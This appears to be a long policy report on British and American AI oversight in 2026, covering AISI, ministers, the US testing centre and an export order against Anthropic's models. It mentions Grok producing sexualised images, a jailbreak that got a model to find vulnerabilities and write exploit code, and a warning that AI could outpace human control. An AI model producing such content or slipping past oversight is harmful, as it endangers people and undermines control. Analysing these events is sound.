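AISI has no legal powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). Her complaint is a stronger argument against the voluntary system than against AISI's testers, because even if they had found the problem in advance, they could only have told the company and the government.

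Because access is voluntary, AISI's whole way of working also depends on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to check, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company that dislikes AISI's findings could stop sharing models, and AISI's leaders might soften a report to prevent that. There is no public evidence that they have. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which reflects badly on the companies. But outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished findings are harsher than the published ones.

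In September 2026 the threat to AISI's access came from the White House, which asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, although ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to all the new models. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," said the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

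The episode supports part of the case for the voluntary approach. Most of the companies that matter are American or Chinese, so British law has limited reach over them. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing its models there later. A company is also unlikely to defy its own government to satisfy a British inspector. Voluntary agreements gave AISI access to models within months, while Parliament had still not passed legislation three years after Bletchley. Still, a legal power would help when a company wants to sell in Britain and simply doesn't want to be tested.

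The committee wants to keep AISI as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator that could require independent checks and delay or ban a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This would let AISI keep its cooperative relationship with the companies, though they might tell it less if they expected its findings to reach the regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as helping private testing firms and developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. That work would be harder for a company or a foreign government to interrupt, but it would not give ministers warning of a dangerous model before its release.

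## Advisers, ministers and officials in the British government's turn to AI risk in 2026

AISI can warn the government about a dangerous model, but someone with more power has to act on the warning. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 after Keir Starmer resigned, at first seemed unlikely to do so. He had said little about AI, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, and his early priorities were the cost of living, social care and giving more power to the regions. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

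### The July reorganisation

On his first day Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had housed AISI. Most of DSIT's work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) under Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. Four days later the government announced an AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that the taskforce would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and that AISI would move there too.

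These changes were not obviously about risk. The taskforce's stated aims were growth, better public services and wider use of AI. Ministers defended the end of DSIT in similar terms. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a ministerial statement that every department should deal with technology because it is the foundation of all future industry and public services. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, told Ball that DSIT also had problems, including low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

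Critics thought the change would waste time. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called it "a big mistake", and Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to the business magazine Raconteur. The Institute for Government estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity. Industry estimates suggest the change could cause a six-month delay. That would be a quarter of the two years that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in January Britain had to secure a foothold in AI.

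Both sides may be right, because the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. AISI and Narayan moved closer to the Prime Minister. Officials working on research funding or the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state investor whose oversight is now split between two departments, had to get used to new managers. The critics were making forecasts in July, and it is still unclear how many people left. Even for AISI the gain was smaller than it looks, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had already been advising the previous Prime Minister.

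### From September to the cyberattack

MPs questioned Burnham about AI in the Commons on 9 September. A safety researcher at Anthropic had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and the Financial Times had reported that the company was withholding its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

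Burnham went further in a speech on 22 September, a week after King Charles had convened a meeting on AI. Britain was due to lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham promised to make AI central to its presidency. He wanted countries to agree on principles and standards that would give governments more information about AI development. His model was the small working groups that the G20 had formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

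In November the National Cyber Security Centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The Bank of England also warned of risks from frontier models, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*. On Saturday 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, said a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline. That day Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do.

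### What AISI's letter said

AISI's four-page letter to Burnham is dated the next day. Henry de Zoete, a former political adviser, and Nate Burnikell, a career official, signed it as AISI's two directors. The letter summarises three years of technical research, though neither director made a career in such research. The AISI web page that carries the letter still describes the institute as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham abolished the department.

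In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable one, which then develops another, without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

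Much of the evidence came from the companies. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in August Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing AI agents that produced almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

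Partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments might also learn of the mistake late, because companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

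De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that they did not know when progress would speed up, or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, which is a weakness because a company that sells AI agents has an interest in showing how much work the agents do.

They proposed a modest remedy. Within weeks, AISI would publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Inc. Russia's summary includes no request for a new law. That is roughly what one would expect from civil servants, who would not normally call in public for legislation that ministers had not agreed to.

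### How much the letter changed

The public record shows that Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, whose senior MPs question the Prime Minister, and asked AISI to publish the text that afternoon. Officials' advice to ministers is usually private, so publishing the letter was a political choice.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects several commentators' views on Burnham's turn to AI risk. Tom Ough of UnHerd argued that it took the letter and the attack on the DWP to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times described a significant shift by a Prime Minister for whom AI had seemed "largely peripheral" in July. Andrew McDonald of Politico gave a more political explanation, that Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue.

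The dates are a reason not to give the letter too much credit. Burnham had promised more than two months earlier to make AI central to the G20 presidency, and he called Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on the letter. Downing Street says he had also been talking to AISI over the preceding days. The letter therefore probably put in writing what AISI's directors had already told him, in a form he could quote.

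The risk Burnham talked about did change. In September he spoke mostly about jobs, medicine and preparedness, but on 30 November his main subject was whether people would stay in control of AI. The attack alone can't explain that change. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not yet identified them. But people using AI to break into a government department is a different problem from AI systems that nobody can control, and better cyber defences would be enough to deal with the first. No account from inside Downing Street has been published, but my best guess is that AISI led Burnham to warn about control, and that the attack explains much of the attention his warning received.

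### The Prime Minister's adviser

Like a special adviser, the Prime Minister's expert adviser on AI has no legal power but can have enough influence to shape policy. In January 2025 Starmer's government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations in a plan that Clifford had written, according to *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). They included AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning permission and power connections. It probably helped that the plan was mainly about growth, which Starmer already wanted. By July 2026 Clifford was no longer an adviser and had a new Prime Minister to persuade, and he could only criticise the end of DSIT from outside government.

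As an adviser, Leung worked on matters ranging from national security to public services, and Narayan credited her with securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine. When she stepped back at the end of September, the Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course". The government does not appear to have named one by early December, which would mean the post was empty during the weeks when Burnham had most to learn. He could still consult Leung, who had become the taskforce's security adviser, but AISI's directors seem to have done part of the adviser's job when they explained the evidence to him in four pages.

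### The minister

Narayan is a former civil servant who studied at Oxford and Stanford. He entered Parliament in July 2024, became a junior minister in September 2025 and was attending Cabinet ten months later. Such quick promotion depends partly on other people losing their posts, and Burnham dismissed Kendall, Narayan's boss, on the day he promoted Narayan.

Attending Cabinet lets the AI minister hear what colleagues are planning and object before they decide. Burnham said in September that Narayan's presence had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. But Narayan is not a full member of Cabinet, and he divides his time between the Cabinet Office and DBIST without running either. To get money or a new law, he has to persuade ministers who have larger departments and other priorities.

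He also does the public work that officials cannot do for him. He answers to MPs, signs agreements with other governments and speaks for the government when something goes wrong. After the DWP attack he advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their first. McDonald called him the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". That gives him influence, but it means the next reshuffle could remove most of the Cabinet's knowledge of the subject.

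### The official who prepares the papers

Ministers on a Cabinet committee usually base their decisions on a short paper by officials. It sets out the decision needed, the options, the likely costs and any objections from departments. Suppose Burnham's committee had to decide whether companies that sell AI to the government must follow AISI's voluntary standards. An official would ask lawyers whether contracts could require it, the Treasury what it would cost, DBIST whether it would put suppliers off, and AISI whether anyone could check compliance. The official would then try to settle the smaller disagreements before the meeting. Afterwards, the committee's secretariat would write the minutes setting out what departments must do.

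This influence over the options gives an advantage to people who know both AI and Whitehall. Ollie Ilott, who had helped set up AISI, became director general in charge of the AI taskforce in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Director general is one of the most senior ranks in the civil service.

Ilott has to satisfy Vallance, who chairs the taskforce, and both Narayan and Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, to whom it reports. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines, but gave few details of the new taskforce's remit. Coleman and Lawrence argue in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that it needs a protected budget, quick ministerial approval and the power to direct other departments. As a former Treasury special adviser, Lawrence has seen how departments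 can delay work. The comparison with vaccines is limited because officials could count doses, but it is much harder to tell when a country has become safe from advanced AI.

### The summit negotiator

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails the compact would rest on. Under these, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must also benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

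Diplomats have to turn those sentences into a text that other governments will sign. Each G20 leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates for months before a summit. The group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Almost everyone can agree that people should control AI. The third guardrail will be harder to agree on, because somebody has to decide who counts as an independent expert, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in its country's companies.

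The American position is a difficulty. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A British negotiator could start with technical standards, since governments may accept a common way of testing models without agreeing on what the law should require. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

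Agreements between two friendly governments are much easier. In May Narayan signed one with Australia under which the two countries' AI institutes share information and research and can exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Neither country had to restrain its own companies. A compact that limited AI development would require that, as well as a way to catch cheating. Coleman and Lawrence suggest that Britain develop technology to verify whether countries are secretly training new models, which could make Britain useful to both the United States and China.

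Time may be the biggest problem. AISI warned in its letter that automated research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but leaders would not sign the compact until the end of that year. Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait for the summit before acting.

### Results by early December

The clearest results so far are inside government. Burnham chairs a Cabinet committee and has ordered an investigation into the DWP attack and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. No public evidence links the delay to Burnham's call two days earlier.

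The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. As it stands, the bill would not cover a department such as the DWP, but ministers have offered an amendment that commits them to review whether it should. The bill also does not regulate the development of advanced AI.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto had pledged binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government would make its voluntary testing agreements compulsory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Ministers had still not introduced a bill by December 2025, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed competing priorities. Downing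 Street's announcement of 30 November 2026 did not mention a bill.

Britain could write some of Burnham's guardrails into its own law without the G20's approval. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. A duty to report serious AI incidents, like the hypothetical rule described earlier, would be a fairly small first step.

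## Turnover at the top of the US AI testing centre

The US government's counterpart to AISI lost two directors between April and July 2026 and still seemed to have no permanent director in early December. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff kept testing advanced models through most of these changes, but in June 2026 the administration told them to stop publishing their reports.

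### The institute under two presidents

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She oversaw agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, also appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, as head of AI safety. According to NIST, the institute chaired a taskforce on national security risks whose members included the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and ten national laboratories. Congress had not set out any of these duties in law, so a new Commerce Secretary could rewrite them.

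Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Lawfare reported that the administration planned that month to dismiss 497 NIST employees still on probation, the trial period at the start of a federal job. The plan was especially dangerous for the institute, which was barely a year old and so must have had many recent recruits.

The institute remained, but without "Safety" in its name. In May, officials still planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and give it largely the same duties, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the final name in June, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The promise was odd because companies had worked with the institute voluntarily.

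The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* changed the rhetoric more than the centre's duties. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' models and to resist foreign regulation he considered burdensome. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI did not join other big developers in signing up to help the institute in 2024. By May 2026, xAI had a testing agreement with the centre.

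### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run the centre. He was out of the job after four days.

Accounts differ on who removed Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. But according to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says the White House made the decision, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic.

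These accounts may describe the same events, because a department can announce a White House decision as its own. The White House version seems more likely. At about that time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials were Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

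Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration that had nothing to do with Burns. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Another part of the government turned away Burns, a former Anthropic employee who could have helped to judge the company's work.

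A reasonable argument for caution about someone like Burns is that he would have overseen tests of models from his former employer and its competitors. Governments often deal with such conflicts by making people sell their shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his Anthropic stake, or by keeping them out of certain decisions. Keeping the director out of decisions would be awkward at a centre that tests only a handful of companies, because he or she would miss much of the work. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a newsletter, mentions concerns about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which might mean this kind of conflict, but the other accounts point to the political quarrel.

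Either way, Burns lost the post despite his ability. His earlier job at OpenAI apparently caused no trouble, and Christiano, who also came from OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July. The objection seems to have been to one employer at a particular moment. That is hard to plan for, because nobody joining an AI company can know whether a future president will be fighting with it. The case also suggests that a department's offer provides little security until the White House has approved the candidate. Someone in Burns's position would be wise to ask about that approval before resigning from another job.

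### Chris Fall and the acting director

The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who was a much safer choice politically. Fall's experience was mostly in managing government science. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was already advising the deputy secretary of commerce, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had also held several posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

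Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The department gave no reason, Rozen reported that day. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That could be true, given how quickly the department had to replace Burns, but its April announcement called Fall the centre's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall too, but the news accounts from July describe only a resignation.

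Arvind Raman then became acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken over the whole of NIST three weeks earlier and now ran both. The department said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. There was still no permanent director on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, and none appears to have been appointed by early December.

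### What staff can do without a director

Specialists can design a test, run it and write up the result without much help from a director. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as they had since the Biden years. Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. That is the company's own account of a favourable verdict, but it shows that the researchers were working during the summer. In July, the month Fall left, the centre and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

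A director is more useful for work that requires authority or access. Someone has to decide which tests come first when there is time for only a few, negotiate with companies, and persuade senior officials to read the results. Kelly's agreements gave the staff models to test. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials in June, after the government had restricted exports of the company's models. Most of the staff would not have been invited to those meetings, though Fall would have had little to offer there without their test results.

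Even with a director, the centre had little influence. Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. In early July, while Fall was still in charge, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government. The Commerce Department took part, but the centre did not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. An experienced director with the President's confidence might have changed that, but there is little sign that Fall, though experienced, had that confidence.

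### The end of the public reports

Fall was also in charge when the public reports stopped. In June, administration officials including Cairncross told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models and sharing the results inside government. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why.

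The pause had at least one exception, the Kimi K3 assessment. But Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for the centre to research such propaganda and censorship and publish its evaluations where appropriate. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

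Some Republicans also objected. Senator Ted Budd, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that its findings help outside researchers, and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid insecure models. A writer in Tech Policy Press objected more generally that people cannot easily contest a government decision if the evidence behind it is secret.

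The order came as officials worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The case for secrecy is therefore much the same as the case for keeping some of AISI's research private. But AISI also publishes findings, so a complete halt is hard to justify on these grounds alone. The centre could leave out the method of an attack and still report how well a company's safeguards worked.

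### What $10 million a year buys

The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. According to Transformer, it has about $15 million to spend this year because it is also drawing on a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. Britain's AISI gets about eight times the $10 million the centre receives from Congress and has more than three times the staff.

That probably leaves the American centre with a few dozen people. If a specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 and leaves nothing for computing. The staff have to cover several kinds of weapons risk, assess foreign models, help write technical standards and coordinate with other agencies.

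Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. However, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have found fewer because its team is small, or it may have reported its findings privately. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the documents.

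The centre may get more money. A bill to establish it in law would raise its funding to $20 million, and OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Why the centre struggles to recruit

Like AISI, the centre has to compete with AI companies' pay, and its recruits must also accept a less secure job. After the dismissals planned in February 2025, the Commerce Department began another round of layoffs that October, including staff at NIST. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the White House budget office counted about 600 layoffs across the department, while a Commerce official counted about 440. A judge temporarily blocked them. Even if few of those people worked on AI, researchers considering a move from a company would have noticed the layoffs.

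The work has also become less attractive. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, but the centre's staff can now rarely do so. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on their findings. The people best qualified to test advanced models have usually worked at one of the few companies that build them, so excluding former Anthropic employees rules out a sizeable share of a small group. Burns's removal may also put off researchers at other companies, such as Google or OpenAI, who can't be sure that their own employer will stay in favour.

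The director's post is even harder to fill, because any serious candidate knows how long Burns and Fall lasted and that two White House officials have been helping to run the centre. Raman had already been reviewing candidates for several weeks when Fall left. The long delay since then might mean that good candidates are refusing the job, or that the administration has not decided what it wants a director to do.

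### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where decisions were made. The following month, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House link was informal. Officially, the centre is still part of NIST and Raman is still in charge, but its senior staff seem to have a second, more powerful set of managers at the White House.

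Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the hope is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will make such policy in the public's interest. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President. They have a point, because the centre had little influence when it was two levels down in the Commerce Department.

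Events so far somewhat support the critics. Cairncross helped to stop the public reports months before the reporting line changed, so the White House has already used its influence to keep findings from the public. However, there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. There is also little sign yet of the benefits the optimists expect.

The best available check would be to compare the centre's reports with AISI's on the same models. A larger budget would not settle the argument, because the White House could provide one and still suppress awkward findings. If AISI kept finding serious weaknesses in American models that the centre's reports left out, the critics would probably be right, although differences in testing methods could explain a few cases. Their case would also be stronger if the centre published criticism of Chinese models but never of American ones. Congress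 could ask for the drafts, which would show whether officials had removed only dangerous technical details or had also softened the conclusions.

The optimists' prediction is easier to check. If they are right, the centre's officials should take part when the government decides whether to restrict a model, and their test results should sometimes change the decision. The strongest evidence would be a case in which the centre found a serious problem and the White House acted on it against the wishes of a company it favoured.

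## White House and Commerce officials in the export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. The government had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never used export controls to decide who could use an AI model. A few people around the President made the decision, and most accounts of how they made it come from anonymous officials.

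### The offices and their powers

Several offices close to the President deal with AI, but very few of them can order a company to do anything.

| Office | Main work | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office | Houses the President's closest aides, including the chief of staff, lawyers and policy advisers | None in law; aides pass on what the President wants |
| National Security Council (NSC) | Brings the President together with the heads of the main security and foreign policy departments; its staff prepare the decisions | None in law |
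| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the President on science and technology, and coordinates agencies' work on them | None in law |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Draws up the President's budget and reviews agencies' most important draft regulations | Indirect; it can hold up a regulation or the money for a programme |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department | Runs export controls on goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses | Can require, grant or refuse licences, and penalise companies that export without one |

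An aide in the White House Office or on the NSC staff therefore has to persuade an official with legal authority to use it. The President can dismiss most of these officials, which helps the aide a great deal.

Influence among these offices depends a lot on who holds the posts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed the people running AI policy in mid-June, including Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, whose department does not oversee AI testing. Bessent got involved because Mythos might help criminals attack banks, and he had persuaded Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, to reopen communication with Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. Anonymous sources told Axios that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not treated the matter as urgent enough.

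### From Amazon's report to Lutnick's letter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

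How the government learned of this is less certain. According to two people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

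On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Commerce set a 90-minute deadline, according to Herrera and Nolan. An unnamed US official told Axios that Trump then had Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that a letter was coming (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The letter arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Amodei realised that the models would have to come down and rang Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

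The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser until March, wrote publicly that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat.

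Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the fullest official account a month later, in testimony to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that such assessments happen at CAISI, the department's testing centre. If CAISI began its assessment only after Jassy's call, it had about a day to complete it. The government had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, so Kessler may have been referring to that work, although it had not led anyone to stop the launch.

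### Who wanted the models withdrawn

Some officials had wanted export controls for weeks. In The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, two anonymous White House officials trace the dispute to the list of organisations getting early access to Mythos. Anthropic had told the administration that there would be 111, and officials approved them. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them, the officials said. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off its access, but the officials had lost confidence in the company.

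One of these officials said people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) pressed for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. When Amazon's warning arrived, officials decided to ask Trump to authorise the controls. By this official's account, Jassy's call affected the timing more than the outcome.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Herrera and Nolan also describe the NSA as pushing for controls before Fable's release, but they credit the Post, so they are not a second source. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* supports the part about China, but it also relies on an anonymous source. A person close to Anthropic told The Washington Post that the company had not withheld a partner's name. The White House officials also had a motive to describe a long series of lapses, because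 security experts were accusing the government of overreacting to one small flaw. The Pentagon's position is the easiest to believe, because its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order afterwards.

No agency that reportedly wanted the models withdrawn could have done it alone. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and pressure its own contractors. Bessent's Treasury Department runs economic sanctions, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because it exempts "informational materials". Export law was the most usable tool, and Commerce administered it. Lutnick had played only a marginal part in the argument about Mythos until then, according to officials cited by the Post. His legal authority brought him into it, and within a week he was standing beside Trump at the G7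 summit in France.

Most likely, security officials and Bessent made the case for the order, Trump agreed, and Lutnick signed it. Anonymous officials told both Axios and The Washington Post that Trump gave the authority. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Those agencies could still have lobbied for weeks, but the officials who urged caution had no formal stage at which to put their objections in writing or ask for a delay.

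### An untested use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in private, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

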